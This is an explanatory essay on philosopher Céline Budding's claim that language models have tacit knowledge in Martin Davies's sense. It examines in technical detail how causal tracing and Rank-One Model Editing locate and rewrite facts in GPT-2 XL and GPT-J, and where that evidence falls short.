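# Céline Budding on causal tracing and knowledge editing as evidence that language models know things

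## What Budding requires before a language model can be said to know something

Céline Budding is a philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI) who studies what large language models learn from text. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Budding came to philosophy from computational neuroscience and finished a doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology in November 2025. Budding now works as an AI governance consultant for the Dutch national government, according to the article *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* in the university's magazine, Cursor.

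Budding's central argument is that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge, in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990, and that preliminary evidence suggests some already have. It appears in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025), which the journal *Philosophy of Science* published online in April 2025. Budding's dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, builds the idea into a wider framework for explaining what LLMs do. It first defends describing LLMs as having inner representations, using criteria from the philosopher Rosa Cao. It ends by assessing two experimental methods, and Budding thinks at least one of them finds tacit knowledge.

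An LLM asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris". It may do so because something inside it links Paris to France and is used whenever the topic comes up. Or it may have learned a frequent question together with its frequent answer, and may process every other question about Paris separately. The answer is the same in both cases. Budding's early project summary, *Do large language models have conceptual knowledge?*, already held that behaviour cannot settle the matter, and that researchers have to examine how a network gets from input to output. The 2025 paper uses evidence of this kind from 2022, when Kevin Meng and colleagues located facts inside a model and rewrote them. What such an experiment can prove depends on the standard it has to meet, which Budding takes mostly from Davies.

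### Inside a transformer

LLMs of the kind Budding discusses are transformers, a network design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this layer as a look-up table with one row for each token. In RoBERTa-base, a small transformer from 2019, the table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers each. RoBERTa-base was trained to fill in missing words, whereas an LLM predicts the next one. The model also adds information about where each token stands in the text.

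The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, so the vector for "Tower" can include information about the "Eiffel" before it. The MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last block, an output layer gives each possible next token a probability. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability.

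A model's weights, which include the rows of the look-up table, are numbers set during training that stay fixed from one input to the next. The network computes its activations afresh for each input, so whatever it retains of a fact between one question and the next has to be in its weights.

### Explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and conformity

Budding adopts Davies's scale for knowledge of rules. The strong end is explicit knowledge, which a system has when it stores a rule or fact in a readable form, looks it up and uses it. Expert systems such as Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base from the 1980s, work this way. Such a program might store the statement "Paris is the capital of France", retrieve it when a user asks, and use it to answer "Paris". Neural networks contain no such statements. Their weights determine how they process an input, and individual weights do not generally correspond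 to individual rules.

The weakest requirement is conformity, which a system meets if its behaviour matches a rule, whatever internal process produces that behaviour. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but they fit equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog, because the two features go together in the pictures. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule the answers fit, but Budding points out that this rule would still only describe what the network does. It wouldn't show which part of the network to change in order to change the answers.

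This happens in practice. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because of a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier scored well on them and the problem went unnoticed.

A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not written out anywhere in the system but describes an internal structure that causes its behaviour. Budding offers two readings of what makes such knowledge tacit. On the epistemic reading, it is tacit because it is hard to find. A programmer can read a rule off a database but needs experiments and interpretation to find one in a neural network. On the stricter metaphysical reading, knowledge is tacit only if nobody could describe the structure in meaningful terms, even in principle. A grammar rule that researchers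 located in a network would then count as explicit. Budding's argument needs the epistemic reading, because it relies on experiments that assign a meaning to a component of the network.

Noam Chomsky proposed that tacit knowledge of grammar guides how people speak, even though they cannot state the rules. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many different sets of rules fit the same speech, so if speakers do not explicitly represent any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides them. The same objection applies to tacit rules of any sort, including those in the cats and dogs example. Budding prefers Davies's account to Chomsky's partly because it can answer this objection. Davies specified what the inside of a system must be like for it to have tacit knowledge of a rule. Researchers can test for this with an intervention, which means deliberately changing something inside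 the system to see what depends on it.

### Davies's three constraints

Budding explains the constraints with a toy network that has two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are unfinished sentences about landmarks, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". After training, it completes them all correctly, so it conforms to the rules about which landmark is where, but Budding requires more than this for knowledge.

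The first requirement is that the model's inputs and outputs stand for something, which Davies called semantic description. Neither Davies nor Budding spells out what this takes, but Budding accepts that an LLM meets the requirement because its inputs and outputs are word sequences with conventional meanings. Almost any language model will therefore meet it. The requirement matters because it makes it possible to sort sentences by meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" are quite different strings of words, but the same fact completes both.

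The main constraint, causal systematicity, is that the processing inside the network has to mirror those patterns of meaning. Given several input–output pairs with a common pattern, Davies asked whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for all of them. In the toy network, one component would mediate every step from an Eiffel Tower sentence to "Paris", and another would do the same for the Brandenburg Gate and "Berlin". A network without such components can still get every answer right by memorizing each sentence with its ending. Each sentence then has its own causal path, and nothing inside the network reflects that many of them concern the same tower.

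Suppose the toy network completes 200 sentences, with twenty wordings for each of ten landmarks. If it is causally systematic, it has ten common factors, one per landmark, whereas a pure memorizer has 200 separate paths, one per sentence. Altering the common factor for the Eiffel Tower so that it yields "Berlin" changes the ending of all twenty Eiffel Tower sentences and leaves the other 180 unchanged. Altering one path in the memorizer changes only one sentence. The reply to Quine is that intervening can distinguish the two networks even though they gave identical answers beforehand.

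This reply is good but limited. Interventions can separate two rules only if the rules group the inputs differently. A component that serves all twenty Eiffel Tower sentences might carry the tower's location, or it might carry a looser association between the tower and the word "Paris". These 200 sentences would not show which, and finding out would take a different kind of input.

Under Davies's definition, causal systematicity is also relative to a pattern. The toy network needs one factor per landmark, but nothing has to connect the Eiffel Tower to the Louvre. Speaking to Cursor, Budding described a more demanding test, in which researchers change a model so that it places Paris in Italy and then check whether it treats the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower as Italian too. A model could be systematic across different wordings of one fact and still fail this test completely. The pattern must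 therefore be specified before anyone can say whether a model has tacit knowledge "about Paris".

Davies's remaining constraint, syntactic structure, concerns how an input engages the right component. Syntax here means the physical properties of an input that determine its causal effects, not its grammar. A network processes only numbers, so for all Eiffel Tower sentences to engage the same component, their representations must share some property that causes them to do so. In the toy network, this could be the activation of a single unit, or a single pattern of activation, that occurs whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower.

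### The coffee objection and the embedding layer

Davies thought that neural networks fail this requirement. They use distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for a thing, and the pattern changes with the context. A network is likely to represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is common to all coffee inputs. Without a shared property, different inputs may engage different causal processes. Davies concluded that there is no causal common factor and therefore no tacit knowledge.

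Budding keeps the other two constraints and loosens this one. Inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property. It is enough if the model maps them to nearby regions of a vector space. Budding does not fix a measure of nearness, but a common one is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when u and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

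The loosening is reasonable because a common factor never required strict identity. A single unit in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x + b, and in the simplest designs it responds whenever the sum is above zero. Infinitely many input vectors x meet that condition, so the same unit can respond to two slightly different coffee patterns.

But Budding presents the reply as one about architectural features that LLMs have and earlier networks lacked, and that argument is weaker. The coffee patterns in a 1980s network were presumably also similar to one another, though not identical. If similarity is enough, some of the networks Davies had in mind may pass too, and LLMs pass more because the standard is easier than because of any new component.

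For Budding, the new part is the embedding layer, "a kind of semantic categorizer" that groups similar inputs together. Budding describes a word embedding as containing information about the context of a word as well as the word itself, but this is not true of the embeddings that a transformer's embedding layer produces. The layer is a look-up table, so "coffee" gets the same row in every sentence. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) distinguishes the static embedding, which a token always has, from the contextualised embedding, which the attention layers produce.

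The correction helps Budding's case for single words but weakens it for facts. At the input, the two occurrences of "coffee" have identical vectors except for the added position information, so even Davies's strict constraint seems to be satisfied. But the embedding layer has no vector for a sentence, or for a name that spans several tokens. "Tower" has the same embedding in "Eiffel Tower" as in "Tower of London". Nothing in the network can respond to the landmark as such until attention has combined "Eiffel" with "Tower", and from then on the vectors vary with context, which is what Davies objected to.

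Grindrod and Grindrod grouped the static embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters by proximity and examined them. They discounted 74, mostly symbols, word fragments and tiny groups. Of the rest, 67 were clear cases of words grouped by meaning, such as body parts, clothing, family relations and sports teams. So Budding is right that this layer categorizes. However, it categorizes individual words, and the similarity it captures is not much use for telling facts apart. For example, the most central members of one cluster are Germany, Spain, Italy, Russia and France, so a model that gives different capitals for France and Germany has to separate the two in later layers.

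Later layers can evidently group tokens by meaning even when the embedding layer contains no information about meaning. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) trained small models, with at most half a billion weights, on top of a frozen embedding table. Each row was a compressed picture of the characters in a token, so the table recorded what the token looks like but not what it means. A frozen model and an otherwise identical one with an ordinary table learned at nearly the same rate. Their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 22.3 for the frozen model and 11.4 for the other, are best ignored because guessing among four options would give about 25.

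In ordinary models, too, much of the processing happens after the embedding table. According to *Token Distillation* (2025), which describes a method for adding new tokens to a trained model, the transformer layers hold much of the knowledge of how tokens combine. The method already works well with activations taken after the fourth layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) tracked which input embeddings were closest to the activations at each layer. The early layers added context, and from about the eighth layer on, the activations could no longer be interpreted in terms of the input embeddings. The distance between two tokens' embeddings in the table is therefore a poor guide to the distance between their activations in the middle of the network.

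Budding's constraint can survive this objection if it applies to a later layer. It would then require sentences about the Eiffel Tower to fall in one region, and other sentences elsewhere, at the layer where the supposed common factor operates. Budding leaves room for such a version, and cites findings that vectors "at various stages of processing" reflect meaning. But this version has to be checked for each model. A constraint on the embedding layer could hold by design, since every transformer has one, whereas a constraint on the middle layers would hold only because of what a particular model has learned. Budding's own check is indirect. After researchers edit a fact, the model's answers to paraphrases change as well, which suggests that the paraphrases share a route through the model. Budding also uses this result as the evidence for causal systematicity, so one experimental finding supports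 two of the three constraints.

### Whether to call it knowledge

Even if a model met all three constraints, people might still be unwilling to say that it knows anything. Budding acknowledges this dispute but sets it aside, and uses the word "knowledge" because Davies and the technical literature do. There are serious reasons for doubt. Philosophers often tie knowledge to justified true belief with a definite content. On this view, knowing what the capital of France is requires some concept of France and of a capital. Tacit states may not involve such concepts. For example, a speaker can make verbs agree with their subjects without having the concepts to state the rule. Tacit states also don't look much like beliefs, because people are often unaware of them and they operate in narrow circumstances, such as forming a sentence, whereas a belief can influence many kinds of thought and action.

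Critics make similar points about LLMs in particular. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the debate. Yildirim and Paul allow LLMs "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Goddu and colleagues consider even partly attributing human-like knowledge to LLMs "misguided and downright dangerous", because it misleads people about the technology's limits. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position and grants LLMs a kind of "animal knowledge", meaning that they reliably pass on what people have already reasoned out but have no access to the reasons.

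*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) compares Budding's claim with an argument by Collins and Thorne, who hold that LLMs cannot currently reach the collective tacit knowledge that scientists form by talking in small expert groups. Budding and Collins and Thorne can both be right, because Davies's notion of tacit knowledge concerns causal structure inside one system. A network could have a component that mediates every step from the Eiffel Tower to "Paris" even if the network had never been part of such a group.

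The other doubts also leave the claim about causal structure intact, but they limit what follows from it. A model with tacit knowledge in Davies's sense need not understand what a capital is or have any grounds for its answer, and Budding conceded to Cursor that this is a limited form of knowledge. Experiments on a model could readily address only the doubt about narrow use. The comparison with belief is weak if the tower's stored location affects only how the model completes sentences about where the tower is, and stronger if it also affects the directions the model gives to the tower or what it names as nearby.

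## How causal tracing and ROME locate and rewrite a fact

Budding relies on experiments that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing, which damages an input and then restores activations inside the model to see which ones bring back the right answer. This suggested where the model recalls facts. They then used a method they named Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to write new facts into the weights at that place. Most of their measurements come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

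### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing starts with a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The model processes the sentence three times.

In the clean run, the experimenters alter nothing and record every hidden state, which is the vector for one token after one transformer block. Each block adds the outputs of its attention and MLP layers to the hidden state it receives, so a hidden state accumulates the outputs of all the layers before it.

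In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. This hides much of the information about which landmark the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes far less probable.

The restored run uses the corrupted input again, but at one token and one layer the experimenters overwrite the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, the restored state contained information that the model uses to get from the landmark to the city. The experimenters repeat this for every token and layer. Two differences in probability summarize the results:

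total effect = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

indirect effect of a state = P(Seattle, corrupted run with that state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Each restored run in causal tracing starts afresh with a single hidden state put back. The score is the change in the probability of the correct answer, and it can be large even if the model's top answer is still wrong. A trace therefore ranks hidden states by how much each one helps, but does not find a set of states that is enough to produce the answer. Budding summarizes the method more loosely, as restoring activations iteratively "until the network returns the correct prediction".

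### Where GPT-2 XL recovers the answer

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a hidden state helped most in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this peak, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.) If the 8.7-point figure is right, restoring one vector recovers nearly half of the probability lost to the noise. The effects of different states can't be added together,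 though, because the state at layer 15 feeds into the one at layer 16 and the two contain much the same information.

Some cases also differ from the average. The decisive token is "Windows" when the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" when it gives the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters. The last token of the name matters little in either case.

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to distinguish their effects. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. The information seems to build up over several MLP layers, so the trace identifies a range of layers rather than a single layer.

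The experimenters also tested whether the restored hidden states act through the MLP layers. They restored a state at the subject's last token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way made no such difference. This suggests that an early state identifies the landmark, the middle MLP layers add facts about it, and a later state already includes those facts.

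This led Meng and colleagues to the hypothesis of localized factual association. On this hypothesis, the middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject at its last token and output properties of it that the model memorized in training. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum of these outputs to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, rewriting a single layer should be enough to change the fact.

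Budding describes GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, as the only model in the study, but Meng and colleagues traced several models and found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the pattern again in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models the early attention layers mattered more than the MLP layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) found strong effects at the same two places in Mamba, which is not a transformer and has no MLP layers. They corrupted the input by swapping one subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, instead of adding random noise, which may put a model into states that no real text produces.

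A causal trace covers one sentence at a time. It can show that an internal state helps the model get from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", but not that other sentences about the Space Needle depend on the same component, as causal systematicity requires. To test that, researchers have to change the component and then ask the model about the Space Needle using different wording.

### An MLP matrix as a memory

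An MLP layer in these models has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer one. The second, W, turns the longer vector into the layer's output. ROME changes only W. Meng and colleagues treat the longer vector as a key k and the output as the value v = Wk that it retrieves. (These are different from the keys and values inside attention layers.) The key represents the Space Needle, and the value includes the fact that it is in Seattle. W stores all the pairs in the same numbers instead of giving each pair a separate entry, as a database would.

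An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris begins by finding the key for the subject, k*. The editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", reads the key at the last token each time, and takes the average:

k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N snippets of text that the model generated, and k(xⱼ + s) is the key for the subject after that snippet. The average is useful because the text before a name affects its key. Text after the name has no effect, since each token in a GPT model takes in information only from earlier tokens. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was built in" therefore have the same key at "Needle". Sentences like these meet even Davies's strict requirement of a shared property. Budding needs the looser version only where the text before the name differs.

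Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that edits made with an unaveraged key carried over less well to rewordings. They also found that the original ROME code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys in the same formula, which occasionally caused an edit to break the model completely. Correcting the code hardly changed the overall score for single edits to GPT-2 XL, so the mistake does not undermine the results Budding cites.

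ROME next computes a value vector, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP output at "Needle". It uses up to 20 steps of gradient descent, with all the weights fixed, to minimize the sum of two terms. The first term, −log P(Paris) averaged over prompts with different snippets in front, falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second measures how far the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" have moved from the original ones.

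The second term matters because the model retrieves the same value for a question about the tower's height as for one about its city. The new value has to change the city while preserving everything else, but it doesn't always do so. After an edit that changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated one text that described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

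### The update formula

With k* and v* in hand, the editor replaces W by

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

- Ŵ is the edited matrix.
- C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of existing memories. It records which directions keys commonly take, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row or, for a matrix, swaps rows and columns.
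- v* − Wk* is the gap between the new value and what the old matrix returns for k*. Λ is this gap divided by a single number.

A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Among all matrices that return exactly v* for k*, the formula gives the one with the smallest squared error on the existing pairs, ‖ŴK − V‖², where V holds the existing values. If W was already the best fit to those pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. The new requirement changes this to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right gives the update. Treating W as the best fit is an idealization, because nobody trained the model on a list of keys and values.

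Budding describes the edit as replacing an existing key–value pair with a new one. That correctly describes the effect at k*, but ROME does not search for an old pair. It adds a correction to the whole matrix W that cancels whatever W returned for k*. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is within the range they had identified by causal tracing, and each edit took about two seconds.

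### Why an edit spreads

A small example shows how the correction affects other keys. Each key and value has two numbers, and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The key for the Space Needle is k* = (1, 0). The first number in a value counts towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so Wk* = (1, 0), which means Seattle.

The new value is v* = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and Λ equals the gap because k*ᵀk* = 1. The correction Λk*ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

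| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change at k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | 60% |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0% |

The key (0.6, 0.8) receives only 60% of the change, but that is enough to put "Paris" ahead of "Seattle". If this key belongs to the Space Needle in a different context, the edit has carried over to a rewording, as the editor wanted, but if it belongs to Pike Place Market, the same arithmetic has accidentally moved a second Seattle landmark to Paris. Whether an edit carries over to rewordings (generalization) and leaves other facts alone (specificity) depends on which keys lie close to k*. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) makes the same point about where an editor places a new key.

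Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general formula for the share that reaches another key k:

share = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C reduces the weight of directions that many keys have in common. If k* = (1, 1) and k = (0, 1), the share is 50% when C is the identity. If keys are typically twice as large in the second direction, so that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the share falls to 20%. The share is zero only when the two keys are at right angles after this reweighting. Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, although most overlaps were close to zero and larger models had less overlap. Each edit therefore disturbs other facts slightly, and dozens or hundreds of edits in a row can ruin a model.

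Keys can also be too far apart for an edit to carry over. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) links ROME's poor generalization in the higher layers of GPT-J to rewordings that shift the subject's key. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between a fact's English key and its key in other languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap reached about 0.4 for German at the best layer but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. Even within English, an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. So if ROME rewrites a common factor, it is one shared by sentences with similar keys, and many sentences that state the same fact may not share it.

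### Changing activations and changing weights

Causal tracing changes activations during a single run and leaves the weights alone, so it doesn't affect later inputs. ROME changes weights, so every later input whose key overlaps with k* gets a different output until someone restores the old matrix. Tracing provides evidence about how the model produces an answer it already gives, whereas an edit shows that changing W can make it give a new one. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing had identified, and took this as confirmation of their hypothesis. Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023.

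## Why Budding treats a successful edit as evidence of tacit knowledge

After ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model also gives the new answer to most rewordings of the question, and it seldom moves other landmarks. Budding takes this as evidence of how the model already organized its facts. The argument has four steps:

1. If one causal common factor mediates every transition from inputs about a fact to the matching outputs, changing it should change all of those outputs and no others.
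2. If the model instead memorized each sentence with its ending, rewordings should keep the old answer.
3. ROME edits change the answers to most rewordings and leave most other facts alone.
4. So the edited key–value pair behaves like a causal common factor, which is the main thing tacit knowledge requires.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on which rival explanations it rules out. Budding considers only one rival, the memorizer in step 2.

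### ROME's scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two sets of questions. One was 10,000 records from an existing test, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). Each record had a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer 22.2% of the time before the edits and 99.8% after. ROME also did well on the paraphrases, though less well than two editors trained on zsRE data. GPT-2 XL knew few of the unrelated facts, and its accuracy on them was 24.2% both before and after the edits. The unrelated facts are a weak test of damage because a fact picked at random is unlikely to be closely related to the edited one.

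Meng and colleagues therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement, paraphrases of it, and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. If the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the neighbouring subjects are other things in Seattle. An edit succeeds on the statement and its paraphrases if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and on the neighbouring subjects if the old answer remains more probable. They tested edits on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

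| Success rate (%) | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Prediction for a memorizer | 100 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Prediction for a common factor | 100 | 100 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL after constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
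| GPT-J after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Budding gives no numerical predictions. The two predictions in the table apply steps 1 and 2 to the scores of the unedited GPT-2 XL, and ROME's results are very close to the prediction for a common factor. Budding writes that a fully systematic network would score 100% on both generalization and specificity, but this is too strict for specificity, because an edit that disturbed nothing would leave GPT-2 XL at 78.1%. ROME lowered the specificity score by only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 points in GPT-J, so the specificity evidence is stronger than Budding suggests.

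Other parts are weaker than the table suggests. The success rate records only which of two answers is more probable. On the edited statement, the new answer's probability was higher than the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points, but on the paraphrases the gap was 62.7. The neighbour prompts are also always about different subjects, so they don't test whether the model still gives the right height for the Space Needle, although it retrieves the height from the same value as the city. Step 1 requires that no other outputs change, and a ROME edit is most likely to change outputs about the same subject.

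The result depends on the editing method as well as the model, as the fine-tuning rows show. Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the new statement alone, and the constrained version limits how far any weight can move. Edits made with constrained fine-tuning carried over to only about half of the paraphrases. When Meng and colleagues used it to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL placed him in medicine or physics depending on the wording. After the same edit with ROME, the model credited him with the first vaccine when prompted with "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", and it described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

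Poor generalization after an edit doesn't show that a model memorized its sentences, because the edit may have missed the common factor. Good generalization is more informative, because edits made by fine-tuning don't always generalize. But Meng and colleagues designed ROME to generalize by averaging over many contexts, so the method is partly responsible for the generalization.

### Compelling but preliminary

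Budding calls these results "compelling preliminary evidence". They are compelling because a pure memorizer could not produce them.

One reason to call these results preliminary is that the scores fall short of 100%. Budding suggests that some edits may miss the common factor, or that common factors may not have sharp boundaries, because networks with distributed representations use the same units for several purposes. Better editing should fix the first problem, but blurred boundaries would make causal systematicity a matter of degree. Budding would then have to say how much of it is enough for tacit knowledge, and the paper sets no threshold.

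Budding also mentions doubts about whether causal tracing finds the right place to edit, and notes that the evidence comes from an early model. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect the same results from newer models because they perform better. That reason is weak because a model can give better answers without organizing its facts in the same way.

Budding's dissertation, finished after the paper, builds on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation to set criteria for "surgical" interventions. Roughly, Woodward holds that an intervention shows that one variable causes another only if it changes the second only through the first. ROME meets this condition only approximately, because its correction to the weight matrix also changes the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one. The dissertation still describes the evidence as preliminary.

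### Paraphrases that keep the name

CounterFact's paraphrases change the words around the subject but keep its name, so every prompt about the Space Needle contains "Space Needle". ROME writes its edit at the key for the last token of that name. The 96.4% paraphrase score therefore shows that the model processes the name in much the same way in different sentences. Budding's requirement is broader because it covers all inputs that refer to the same fact. "The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" also refers to the Space Needle, but it ends in "Fair". The edit would reach this description only if the model already forms a key close to the Space Needle's at that token, which the paraphrase score doesn't test.

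Other researchers have found components that respond to different descriptions of one thing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern of activation, or "feature", that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, to phrases like "the coloured bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

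In this experiment, the bridge feature is common to many descriptions of the bridge, but making the model talk about the bridge doesn't show that the feature encodes any particular fact about it, such as its city. A ROME edit changes a particular fact, but the evidence that the change carries over to other prompts comes from prompts that use the same name. Budding's claim would be much stronger if a single intervention changed the city the model gives for a landmark, however the prompt describes it.

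### Whether the old fact was there

ROME optimizes a new value until the model gives the desired answer, which creates a second problem for the inference. Suppose GPT-2 XL had stored the Space Needle's city somewhere else, or in twenty separate memories. The edit might still succeed, because a strong new value at "Needle" could outweigh the contributions from other places. It would also carry over to many rewordings, since prompts that differ only after the name have the same key. A successful edit therefore shows that a fact can be installed at this place and that the model will then use it in response to many prompts, but it doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

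The CounterFact results suggest that ROME does not need an old fact to replace. In 22.2% of cases, the unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, so it can hardly have known the true one. The edits must have worked in those cases too, because even if those cases accounted for the entire shortfall from a perfect 100-point lead, the new answer would still have led by about 90 points on average in them. Researchers could test the objection directly by editing facts about invented landmarks. If a made-up tower's new city carried over to paraphrases as well as the Space Needle's did, success on paraphrases would not be evidence of what the model knew before.

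Budding could reply that causal tracing fills the gap, since it examines how an unedited model produces its answer. Tracing and editing together make a better case than either alone, because tracing indicates that the original answer passes through a particular location in the model, and editing indicates that answers to many different sentences can draw on what is stored there. But they don't establish whether the model's original answers to different wordings came from the same stored content.

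Removing a component would test this better than writing a new one. Beckmann and Queloz describe such an experiment on a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do addition modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it learned a general procedure and got nearly all new sums right. At various points in training, the researchers disabled the components that carried out the procedure to see how well the network did by memorization alone. They also disabled everything else to test the procedure alone. The equivalent for the Space Needle would be to erase what the matrix returns for its key and check whether "Seattle" becomes less probable under every wording.

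### Moving Paris to Italy

The test Budding described to Cursor goes beyond paraphrases. If a model edited to place Paris in Italy also treats the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower as Italian, Budding said, "you might argue it has some form of knowledge".

If the model placed the Louvre in Italy after the edit, the researchers should check that it still places Marseille in France, because the edit might have made "Italy" more probable after anything French. A failure would be hard to interpret. The prompt "The Louvre is in the country of" doesn't contain "Paris", so it may not produce the edited key. The model may have learned the Louvre's country as a separate fact. Or it may go from the Louvre to Paris and from Paris to France, but take the second step in a layer after the edited one. Editing a later layer would not easily solve this, because ROME generalizes poorly in the higher layers of GPT-J,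 according to the 2026 paper on multi-hop questions.

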